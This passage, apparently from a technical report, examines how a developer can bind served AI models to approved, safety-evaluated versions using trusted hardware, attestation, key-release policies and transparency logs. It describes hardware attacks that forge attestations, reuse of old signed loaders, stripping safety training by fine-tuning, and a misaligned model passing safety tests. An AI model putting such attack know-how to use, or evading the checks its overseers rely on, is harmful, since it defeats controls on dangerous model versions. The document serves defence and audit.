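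A dishonest provider with one such key could pose as a protected AMD machine while running a customer's virtual machine with no protection. The provider could also attack a machine whose firmware had no flaws, because SEV lets a provider move a running virtual machine to another host if the customer's policy allows it. The first host checks that the destination has a genuine endorsement key and then encrypts the memory for it. An attacker could pose as the destination and read the memory using a stolen key, even one taken from a machine other than these two hosts.

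SEV let customers require a minimum version of its programming interface, but the firmware itself enforced that rule, so altered firmware could report any version. The firmware check that the WhatsApp auditors criticised had a similar weakness. AMD could also have revoked the key that signed the old firmware, but Buhren and colleagues found no sign that it had in ten firmware files from five motherboard makers. Revoking that key would still have left the stolen endorsement keys valid.

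### Keys that depend on the firmware version

No software update could repair the Naples chips, so Buhren and colleagues proposed a new design for later ones. It mixes the versions of two pieces of firmware into the key. If P is the version of the security processor's operating system and V is the version of the SEV firmware, then

S₁ = KDF(P, S)

S₂ = KDF(V, S₁)

K = KDF(S₂)

The chip's permanent start-up code computes S₁ and then blocks access to S. The operating system receives only S₁, and the SEV firmware receives only S₂. An attacker who installs an old operating system gets the S₁ for that version and can't compute S from it. The stolen endorsement key therefore doesn't match the certificate that AMD issues for current firmware, and a customer who asks for the current certificate will notice the mismatch.

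AMD's later SEV-SNP chips use attestation keys that also depend on the firmware level, though with a slightly different rule. As the account of the WhatsApp audit explained, firmware can derive the keys for lower levels but not for higher ones. A chain of hashes is a simple way to get this behaviour. If sₙ is the secret for level n, then

sₙ₋₁ = H(sₙ).

Someone who steals s₃ can compute s₂ and s₁, but would have to reverse the hash function to get s₄. After AMD fixes the flaw and raises the level to 4, verifiers can require a level 4 key and trust the same chips again.

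This works only if the verifier rejects keys from vulnerable levels. A level 3 key from a vulnerable chip is still a genuine AMD key with a valid certificate, so a key service that accepts any level is no better off than a Naples customer. Buhren and colleagues suggest that AMD could stop issuing certificates for vulnerable versions. That helps customers who fetch a certificate each time, but a previously saved copy would still pass unless the verifier also checked for revocation.

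An attacker who knows of an unpublished flaw in the current firmware can also steal a key for the current level. The required minimum level will not exclude that key until AMD publishes a fix, the cloud provider installs it and the developer raises the minimum.

The start-up code is also a risk because nobody can update it. If a flaw in it reveals S, the attacker can compute the key for every version, including ones AMD has not yet released. The researchers therefore wanted that code to be as simple as possible. Physical attacks can also expose chip secrets.

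The same error could occur in a model deployment without any fault in the hardware. Suppose each production server receives a certificate at installation and uses it for years to identify itself to the load balancer. An attacker steals the certificate's private key through a flaw in the loader. The developer then replaces the loader, but the certificate is still valid, so a machine running version 1 could use it to join the production service and receive users' requests.

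Servers that share keys would create a problem similar to SEV's migration attack. A developer might let a running server pass version 3's data key to a new server so that machines start faster during a surge. If the running server checks only the new server's certificate, an impostor can get the key even if the running server has no flaws. Each certificate should therefore be tied to a particular loader and manifest, with a new private key at every start, and it should expire quickly, like those of PALÆMON's own instances. A server that passes on a key has to apply the same release policy as the key service.

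### Old enclaves on Windows

Windows also lets a program set aside an isolated region of memory called a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave. According to the abstract of the BlueHat IL conference talk *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2025), other programs and even the operating system's kernel cannot access this region, which makes it attractive to malware as well. The code inside must come from a suitably signed module, so an attacker can't simply load their own.

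In 2025, researchers at the security company Akamai asked whether an attacker could load an enclave module made by someone else. They called this "bring your own vulnerable enclave", after "bring your own vulnerable driver", a method attackers already use, in which they install a genuine but flawed hardware driver to gain control of a computer. The researchers' example was an old enclave module from Microsoft's Edge browser with a known flaw, CVE-2023-36880.

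The flaw was that the enclave trusted an address supplied by the surrounding program. That program cannot read or write the enclave's memory, but the enclave can read and write the program's memory as well as its own. If the program passes an address inside the enclave and the enclave doesn't check it, the enclave may read or overwrite its own protected data on the program's behalf. Outflank's *Secure Enclaves for Offensive Operations (Part II)* reports that this let an attacker read and write arbitrary memory. In guidance for developers from March 2025, Microsoft stresses that an enclave can't trust anything it receives from the program around it.

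Microsoft added the missing check to the module, but Outflank found that an attacker could still change the input after the enclave had checked it. Blocking only the original module would therefore not have been enough. None of the public accounts cited here reports that Microsoft revoked the old signed module, so it is unclear whether Windows still accepts it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite this research in their warning, described earlier, about retired enclaves that keep access to decryption keys. Malware that takes over the old Edge module gains a hiding place and whatever that module protects. The consequences would be worse for a model developer, because a retired model loader could give an attacker the key to the current weights.

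Deleting the loader's image from the developer's storage gives little protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, and such an attacker could have kept a copy of every loader the developer deployed.

The attacker also doesn't need to know of a flaw in a loader when the developer retires it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may store encrypted weights in the hope of decrypting them later. A thief with version 3's encrypted file could wait until somebody publishes a flaw in any loader that the file's key policy still accepts. The developer therefore has to remove each loader's access to the key on the day the loader leaves service, even if it has no known flaws, because the attacker could read a published security report as soon as the developer does.

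### Testing a model deployment for the same errors

The tests in the table use old or unapproved components, and every attempt to use one should fail.

| Case | Underlying error | Same error in a model deployment | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot and BlackLotus | The vendor fixed the flaw but left the old software trusted | Version 3 has a better filter, but production still accepts version 2's bundle | Try to start version 2's complete, correctly signed bundle on a production server, then repeat the attempt from the recovery image |
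| BitLocker and bitpixie | The policy recognised the signer and not the exact program | Any loader signed by the developer can get version 3's key | Sign a harmless new build of the loader, leave it off the approved list, and request version 3's key with it |
| AMD SEV on Naples chips | A key remained valid after the firmware that exposed it was replaced | A server's certificate survives a loader update | Save a test server's certificate and private key, update its loader, then try to join the production service from another machine with the saved copy |
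| Windows VBS enclaves | An old signed module with a known flaw can be brought back | A retired loader can still get the current model's key | Request every production key with each loader the developer has ever released, and repeat this after every policy change |

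## What users and auditors can check from outside

The developer can run all of those tests because it controls the servers. A user, or an auditor without server access, can see only the model's answers, any technical data the service returns with them, and the documents the developer publishes.

An outsider checking whether version 3 is in service has to distinguish the version the developer approved, the version it evaluated for safety, and the version that answered a particular request. Suppose the developer evaluates version 3 in June, then changes the filter's threshold in July and approves the result. In August, a misconfigured server answers some users with version 2. The evaluation, the approval and those answers now concern three different release bundles, and the service may use the same name for all of them.

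A signed approval shows which model version the developer permitted, and an evaluation report shows which version the developer tested, provided it gives the manifest's digest. Users can verify which version answered them only through an attestation tied to their own connection.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but not otherwise change. In a model service, each entry could be the digest of an approved loader or manifest. The user's client software would refuse to send requests to any machine whose measurements are not in the log. An insider who wanted version 1 to answer users would first have to add its digest to the log, where anyone could see it.

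The usual design is a hash tree like the one for the 800 GB weight file. Take a log with four entries, whose digests are h₁ to h₄. Its root is

T₄ = H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄)).

After the operator adds two more entries, the root becomes

T₆ = H(T₄ || H(h₅ || h₆)).

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and it works like the earlier check of one block of weights. For the third entry, the operator supplies h₄, H(h₁ || h₂) and H(h₅ || h₆). The client combines these with h₃ and checks that the result is T₆.

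A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten the log. Someone who saved T₄ last month asks the operator for H(h₅ || h₆), hashes it together with T₄, and compares the result with T₆. If the operator has changed or deleted any of the first four entries, the two will not match.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one that includes version 1 and one that omits it, and show them to different people. Each log would pass both checks. To detect this, clients and auditors have to compare the roots they have received, for example through independent organisations that publish every root they see.

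Because log entries are permanent, the operator can still produce a valid inclusion proof for version 2 years after the developer retires it, even against the newest root. A client that checks only for inclusion will accept version 2 indefinitely. To prevent this, either the approvals need expiry dates or the developer has to publish a signed list of withdrawn entries, and the client has to check the date or the list.

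### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing

Apple and Meta have both built AI services that work roughly like this, mainly to convince users that the company can't read their data. In *Private Cloud Compute*, an overview from before that service launched, Apple promises to publish the measurements of all code on the servers in an append-only log and to release the software images within 90 days of logging them. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. An unlisted server can still run, but it can't read requests because the device withholds the key to them. In version-binding, the key service instead withholds the key to the weights.

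Apple gives model files the same integrity protection as code, which should stop anyone from altering them on a server. However, its commitments about the log mention code and software images, not weights. According to Apple's overview, devices require a match with a logged release, and that rule alone would let an old release pass. Apple also has to approve code for each server, so it can keep old releases off its machines, but that control is internal to Apple. An auditor would need to ask how devices treat a release that Apple has replaced.

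Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, describes a log containing digests of Meta's programs, models and system prompts. The log also contains the thresholds for integrity checks, the identities of authorised machines, and a list of withdrawn items. Each kind of item has its own labelled section, so an approval for a prompt can't be used as an approval for a model. Eligible researchers can inspect the programs, but the weights and prompts stay private, and outsiders see only their digests.

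A user's phone checks only the orchestrator described earlier, so it relies on the orchestrator's code to reject a machine running an unapproved model.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log and signs each digest. Meta describes it as a simple third-party log, not a hash tree, so it can't supply the kind of consistency proof described above. Users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite the list. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review by the security company NCC Group, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) objected that Meta's documents called Cloudflare's signatures "inclusion proofs". They also pointed out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users.

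The NCC reviewers, Bakos Lang and colleagues, spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. One, which Trail of Bits also found, was that clients never checked the age of an approval, even though the signed record had a field for the time. Fixing this required an app change, which can take up to three months to reach users' phones. NCC rated the finding medium risk overall, with high impact but low exploitability, while Trail of Bits rated it only informational.

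By April 2025, Meta had added a check that rejected any approval more than 90 days old. Bakos Lang and colleagues accepted the fix, although they had noted that limits of about a week are common for web certificates. The check needs a clock that the server's host can't turn back, so each server uses the later of its own time and the time in the user's request.

According to Meta, approvals now last for weeks for virtual machine images and for months for models, because Meta expects to update models less regularly. Giving software the shorter limit suits a privacy service, where a flaw in the software is the main danger. Keeping version 1 out calls for the opposite order, because under the current limits a mistaken approval of its weights would be among the last to expire.

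Meta's list of withdrawn items covers this case if someone notices the mistake. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each expires after 24 hours. An attacker who blocked new lists could keep a withdrawn model in use for 21 to 24 hours. A model that Meta replaced but forgot to withdraw would stay acceptable for months. The developer in the example should retire and withdraw version 2 on the same day.

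A logged digest of private weights lets outsiders see that today's model is the same as last month's, but not whether either had safety training, because version 1's digest looks like any other 64-character string. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing the private files with a third party, so that someone could later prove exactly what the servers were running. An outsider also needs a published safety evaluation that refers to the same digest.

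### From a safety evaluation to the served version

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tried to trace a model's answer to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it, using only public documents and ordinary access. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. None offered a complete link that an outsider could verify.

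Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change records, retirement, safety evaluations and similar matters, with a maximum of 37 points. The average score was 16.4, and the range was from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers reveal more than the totals:

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
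| A documented name that stays fixed to one version | 5 |
| A public list of which version each alias currently means | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the served version is the one evaluated | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify the dated versions that were tested. Customers can request a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but they cannot tell from the card whether the results came from that version.

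Anthropic partly identifies the version it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations used the final released snapshot. But as in the Opus 5 card described earlier, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several snapshots, including ones without safeguards, so readers can't tell which of those scores came from the released model.

A company can also replace a model without changing the name users see. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a developer service disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using.

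Abraham and Bucknall also compared the companies with seven hosts, which serve models from several developers. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The later date may be intentional. But for the 800 GB model, retiring version 2 from the developer's own servers would not remove it from a partner that had its own copy and key.

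The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same deployment later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the missing link is technically possible, which seems right. However, without hardware attestation, the evaluator has to trust the host to report the hash accurately.

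One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measures only public disclosure. Any of the nine companies might keep a precise internal record of which version it tested and served, and a low score is not evidence that a company served the wrong one.

### Referential security

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give the missing link a formal definition. An identifier i, such as "model-v3", leads to some configuration s, which covers the release bundle and the systems that serve it. They call the rule that leads from one to the other a resolution, r. A context C is a set of observations c, such as every request from European users in October. The identifier is stable over C if

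r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

with the same s each time. A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim, and if it leads to an actual configuration. Otherwise the claim is unbound, even if it was true of the system that someone tested.

Suppose an evaluator finds on Monday that "model-v3" refuses nearly all harmful requests, and on Tuesday some requests under that name start going to version 2. Monday's result is still true of version 3, but Tuesday's users can't rely on it because their requests may reach version 2. If another evaluator gets a worse result on Wednesday, neither can tell whether the original finding was wrong, their methods differed, or the model changed.

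Under the definition, a name becomes unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations, so someone has to decide which differences are material. A new system prompt is probably a material difference, unlike a replacement network cable. A manifest settles this in advance, because any change to a listed file creates a new version.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether system_fingerprint, a field that OpenAI already returned with its answers, could identify a configuration. The field is meant to identify the system behind each answer. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, always sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account. Each name, including those with a fixed date, returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for only 7.2% to 18.8% of a name's answers.

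The system fingerprint in OpenAI's API responses may change with the hardware or serving software as well as the model's weights, and OpenAI does not publish its precise meaning. An auditor who sees a new fingerprint can't tell a routine server update from a different model, so auditors can't use the field to verify the model version. OpenAI now lists it as deprecated.

The paper proposes two improvements. In the first, the provider attests to the loaded configuration, much as described earlier, and also signs each answer with a key that the hardware ties to that configuration. Unlike the connection checks in Meta's service, which convince the user at the time, a signed answer could also convince an auditor months later. In the second, the provider could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced the answer while keeping the model secret.

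Attestation needs the provider's cooperation, and Ristea and Mavroudis concede that it does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. They also consider it expensive at commercial scale. Their alternative, behavioural fingerprinting, needs no cooperation because an outsider identifies the model from its answers.

### Identifying a model by its answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so a single different answer proves little. A tester instead sends the same prompts many times, records the distribution of answers, and later compares it statistically with a new set. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this as a choice between two hypotheses. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters when the tester recorded the baseline and θ₁ for its parameters now, the hypotheses are

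H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ and H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁.

A false positive is an alarm when nothing has changed, and a false negative is a change that the test misses. The test compares the service only with the baseline, so if the service was already running version 2 when the tester recorded the baseline, the test will pass for as long as version 2 stays.

Other methods try to identify the model. LLMmap, a 2025 tool that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, used eight specially written queries to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Such a tool can identify only models it already has samples from, and an outsider is unlikely to have samples from a secret helpful-only version. Ristea and Mavroudis add that methods for telling different models apart may not detect a small change to one model.

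Continuous monitoring can be very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return for each possible next token, which can shift even when the text of the answer stays the same. The researchers queried each service hourly and compared each set of 24 samples with the 24 before it. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. They estimated the yearly cost at $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

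They found 37 suspected changes across 29 model services from seven providers, and 34 of them involved models with public weights. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms.

For version 1, a tester could simply measure refusals. Suppose version 3 answers 5% of a set of harmful requests and version 1 answers 95%, close to the extremes in the study by Dombrowski and colleagues. The tester sends five requests and raises an alarm if the model answers at least three. If the answers are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

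10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

and the chance of missing version 1 is the same. That sounds excellent, but an hourly test runs 8,760 times a year and would raise about ten false alarms. If the tester waits for all five answers before raising an alarm, false alarms fall to about one in 3.2 million tests, but each test then misses version 1 about 23% of the time.

Version 2 is much harder to detect because it also refuses most harmful requests. If it answers 10% of them and version 3 answers 5%, the tester needs roughly 290 requests to keep the rates of false alarms and missed detections each near 5%. All these figures hold only if the test requests reach a server running the wrong version, which may not happen if only a few servers are running it.

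A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send them to version 3 while other users get version 2. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that other people can repeat the test, while keeping the rest secret and changing them regularly. If responses to the secret prompts change but responses to the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the test. The secret prompts would have to look like normal traffic from many accounts and locations. Testers may also face legal limits. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be used to restrict it.

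Even a perfect statistical test can't prevent the wrong version from being served, because it needs answers from that version first. With hourly queries, collecting 24 samples after a change takes a day. A large change might trigger the alarm sooner, but by then version 1 could already have helped someone make a weapon, and the alarm does not stop the server. Outside monitoring is still useful for services that offer no attestation, and it could reveal a fault in a service that does.

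### What an auditor should request

For the 800 GB model, an auditor should ask for evidence on each of the three questions and check that the digests match, because a production policy, an evaluation report and a server's attestation can all be genuine but refer to different manifests.

| Question | Evidence to request | Signs of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the developer approve? | All three manifests, the model inventory, every production policy and its signed change history, and proofs that the log includes version 3 and that nobody has rewritten it | Version 1 in a production policy, even briefly, or version 2 still approved after its retirement |
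| Which version did it evaluate? | A report that gives a manifest digest for each score, and supervised access to hash the weights | A score from a test copy or an unnamed snapshot presented as version 3's |
| Which version answered? | Fresh attestations from production servers, the key service's log and, if available, signed answers | A server that can't attest, or a production machine that received version 1's key |

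The auditor should choose the nonces for the attestations and request attestations from every server, since software can collect and check them automatically. If two of 200 servers are running version 2 and the auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two is only 19%.

The developer could leave a server off the list it gives the auditor. The auditor should compare that list with the load balancer's record of machines that received user traffic. The auditor should also connect through several ordinary accounts and check that the servers that respond are on the list.

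The auditor also needs the dates when the production approvals for versions 1 and 2 expired or the developer withdrew them. The auditor should then watch the developer repeat its refusal tests with both versions on a production server. If a cloud partner also hosts the model, the auditor should request the same evidence from the partner, because the developer's records may not cover the partner's servers.

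## What version-binding guarantees and where it stops

An auditor could find all of this evidence in order and still be wrong about version 1. The attestations depend on chips that the auditor can't inspect, and no log covers a copy that someone made before the developer encrypted the weights.

The guarantee is therefore conditional. Nobody can decrypt and serve a barred version if all of these hold:

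- The hardware is sound, so an attestation truthfully describes the machine that sent it.
- The measurements cover everything that affects the model's behaviour.
- The key release policy is correct and current.
- The people who approve versions are honest and control their own accounts.
- No unencrypted copy of the version exists, and no usable key exists outside the key service.

Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances that each condition fails in a given year. The chance that someone serves version 1 is then at most

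p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅,

whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 5% for stray copies, 2% each for measurements and policy, and 0.5% each for hardware and approvers. The total is 10%. Perfect hardware would lower it only to 9.5%, while halving the risk from stray copies would lower it to 7.5%. The real risk is probably smaller than the sum, because a stray key does no harm until somebody finds it. The sum is still a reasonable guide to what the developer should fix first.

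If the measurements are incomplete, as they were when WhatsApp's servers read unmeasured settings, a server can pass attestation while running altered software. If the policy is out of date, an old signed loader can still get a key. Either way, the key service follows its policy and its log looks normal. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers gaps in measurement perhaps the most likely failure.

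### Physical attacks on server TEEs

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in server processors. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both of these attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and Intel acknowledges that either can be used against the keys that sign SGX attestations. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven says its own device cost under 50 euros.

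SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team believed a more advanced device might work on DDR5, the memory in newer servers, because nobody had fixed the underlying weakness. That October, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers published a DDR5 attack called TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report without using a TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU work with no protection while passing both checks.

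Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly by buying second-hand. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system kernel.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these attacks, became public in September 2026. It exploits the same weakness that lets an attacker restore an old policy file, but in the server's memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores there but can't verify that the data it reads back is current, and old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine, replaced its launch measurement with a trusted machine's, and obtained a validly signed report containing the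 false measurement.

| Attack | Platforms | Access needed | Equipment cost | Vendor reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers (DDR4) | Direct physical access to the memory | Up to about $1,000 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX on the same generation, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Limited physical access to the motherboard | About $50 | Out of scope; Intel points to an optional protection on newer chips |
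| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 (DDR5) | Physical access and control of the kernel | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's firmware, with no visit | None | AMD released firmware updates |

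DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's chips than on Intel's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The $159 figure excludes assembly and the researchers' development work, but they have published their designs, so others can skip most of that work. At these prices, the cost of equipment is no longer much of a deterrent, and the remaining obstacle is physical access to the server.

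Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks fall outside the protection they promise for their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors and leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation. In response to WireTap, Intel recommended that customers run their servers in physically secure places or choose cloud providers that do, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

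This fairly describes what the vendors sold. But customers often buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the machine's operator, who has physical access to it.

New hardware could close the gap, but a software update probably can't. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap's successor TEE.fail, to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. It notes that SGX on consumer processors did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger method when it raised SGX's protected memory limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. The 800 GB weight file is about 1,600 times larger than the old limit, so a model developer is the kind of customer for whom Intel made the change.

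Fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check. Intel suggests this mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that it limits some of what DDRop can do on TDX but does not prevent the forged attestation, which matters most to a key service.

Vendors sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one attack that requires physical access, and AMD still issued updates for it in December 2025.

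Two other attacks from 2026 are more worrying for a developer who rents servers, because they don't require physical access to the machines. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD machines. The attack relies on control of the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, so it falls within that model's scope.

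*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan chips. AMD had made those keys depend on the firmware version so that verifiers could trust a vulnerable chip again after it was updated. Anyone with the root secret can presumably compute the key for any version, so raising the minimum firmware version no longer excludes a compromised chip. A cautious developer would stop accepting Milan chips unless it is confident that nobody untrustworthy has ever controlled the machines it uses.

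### How a forged attestation defeats a correct policy

Suppose the production policy is correct and releases version 3's key only to the current loader with version 3's manifest. An attacker who can forge attestations can still get that key. They request a nonce from the key service and put it in a forged report with the approved measurements and their own public key. The signature, nonce and measurements all pass the key service's checks, so it encrypts version 3's data key to the attacker's public key and records an ordinary server start.

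The attacker can now decrypt version 3 on any machine. They still can't get version 1's key under the production policy, because no set of measurements satisfies that policy for version 1. But the test key service has to release version 1's key to someone, so an attacker who can reach that service may be able to get the key with a forged report that matches the test policy.

This is a strong reason to disable version 1's key, or to keep it in a service that is normally switched off. Once nobody can request the key, even a perfect forgery can't obtain it. Most of the other controls on version 1 depend to some degree on an uncompromised chip.

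Someone who already has an unencrypted copy of version 1 could also use a forged attestation to make a server running that copy look like a version 3 server to the load balancer. The server could then receive real users' requests, and users and auditors who asked it for evidence would get version 3's measurements.

The best available defence is to check which chip signed the report. Each attestation key belongs to a particular chip, so a report signed with a stolen key still identifies the machine the key came from. An attacker can buy a server and spend as long as they like attacking it, but a key service that accepts only the developer's own chips will reject its reports. Intel notes that owners can use their machines' certificates to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of known processors as the stricter option and a check on the machine's location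 as the looser one.

With such a list in place, the attacker has to reach a listed machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this could be done by technicians and contractors at the data centre, anyone who handles the equipment in transit, and governments that can compel access. The list offers no protection if somebody fitted a device before delivery, so the developer should inspect each server before adding its chip to the list, and again after any repair that involves the memory.

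Checking the machine as well as its software should also help against diverted connections. In July 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported that an attacker can divert an attested connection so that a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). WhatsApp's Private Processing is among the affected systems. A user of a model service could correctly verify version 3 and then send their question to a different machine.

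### Stolen and published weights

Version-binding works by withholding a key, so it cannot stop anyone who doesn't need one. As noted in the steps for retiring version 2, revoking approvals and destroying keys do not affect decrypted weights or a data key that someone has already taken.

An unencrypted copy could even run in the developer's own data centre. Gloria Z points out that a host can start a second virtual machine beside the approved one and run a different model in it. The approved machine's attestation would still be accurate, because neither machine can observe the other.

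She asks what a company could do with 1% of a data centre that has 10,000 GPUs. At ten GPUs per copy, that hidden share of 100 GPUs could hold up to ten copies of version 1.

She suggests looking for such copies by comparing the declared work with the building's actual power use and network traffic. An inspector could also demand a quick calculation that uses a particular piece of the approved weights. A GPU whose memory holds something else could not fetch that piece in time. She is unsure how fine-grained the power and network signals can be, and ten copies in a building of that size might well escape notice.

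In the extreme case, the developer releases version 3's weights for anyone to download and can no longer use the key to control who runs them. The file's size is only a small obstacle, because a 200 GB quantized copy could fit on three 80 GB GPUs, which many small companies can rent.

### Removing safety training from a copy

Someone who steals version 3 of a model doesn't need version 1, because fine-tuning can undo much of the safety training that version 1 lacks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that fine-tuning removes the protections inside a model, while controls outside it, such as those run by the hosting platform, can persist.

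Ansari's paper classifies mechanisms using published research and company documents, and he did not fine-tune any models. He assigned the readiness ratings himself. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. This was a small check, and it covered the readiness ratings, not the finding about fine-tuning. That finding is still easy to believe, because Dombrowski and colleagues had already undone refusal training with only 51 examples.

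A production server would refuse the altered weights, because their digest differs from version 3's, but any machine without that check would load them.

The developer therefore has to protect version 3's key almost as carefully as version 1's, which is harder because version 3's key has to stay online. Keeping version 1 offline still prevents accidental deployment, but it adds less protection against a capable thief than it seems to.

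A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service faces the same problem without any theft. A customer uploads training examples, and the service produces an adapter that production servers have to load. Each adapter makes a new release bundle, which needs a new manifest. With thousands of customers, two approvers could not read every manifest, so software would have to approve most of them.

If that software checks only the file format, a customer could upload examples that undo refusal training, and version-binding would ensure that the servers run exactly the resulting adapter. The developer should test each adapter on harmful requests before approving it, and keep the filter outside the model, where fine-tuning can't change it.

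### When the approved version is unsafe

A digest identifies a file but contains no information about how the model behaves. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model complies despite its safety training. This does not change the release bundle, so the value in the server's register stays the same and every check passes, even though the model answers a request it should have refused.

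A developer can also approve a model without noticing a fault in it. OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update that flattered its users, and version-binding would have kept that update in service as reliably as a good one. Version-binding would also accept a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, if the safety tests had missed the problem.

The figures from Dombrowski and colleagues give a rough idea of how much version-binding can help. If version 1 complies with 95% of dangerous requests and version 3 with 5%, keeping version 1 out of service reduces harmful answers by a factor of 19. Version-binding doesn't stop version 3 from answering the remaining 5%, which would be 50,000 answers per million dangerous requests.

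Gloria Z distinguishes between showing that software is running unaltered and showing that it follows a policy. A developer can partly close this gap by putting the policy into the measured code. If the loader serves answers only after the filter has checked them, an approved measurement shows that the program includes this check, but not that the filter catches everything it should.

What binding contributes to safety is a fixed object to test, so the developer's test results apply to the model that users actually get.

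### Who controls the approvals

If the approvers sign version 1's manifest for production, every control described so far will help to serve it correctly.

The developer's staff can share the power to approve under the two-of-three rule described earlier. They know the models and can act at night. But all three approvers work for the same company, so an executive who wants a quick release can pressure all of them at once.

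The key service could also require a signature from an outside auditor, who would be harder to pressure than the staff. This advantage shrinks if the developer pays the auditor and can choose another. Like the staff, the auditor would need the model inventory as well as the test results. The auditor should sign the prepared fallback bundle in advance, because if version 3 fails on a Sunday, the developer can't wait until Monday for a signature. Adding an auditor shifts some of the trust to the auditor without removing it. Gloria Z makes the same point about inspections at chip factories.

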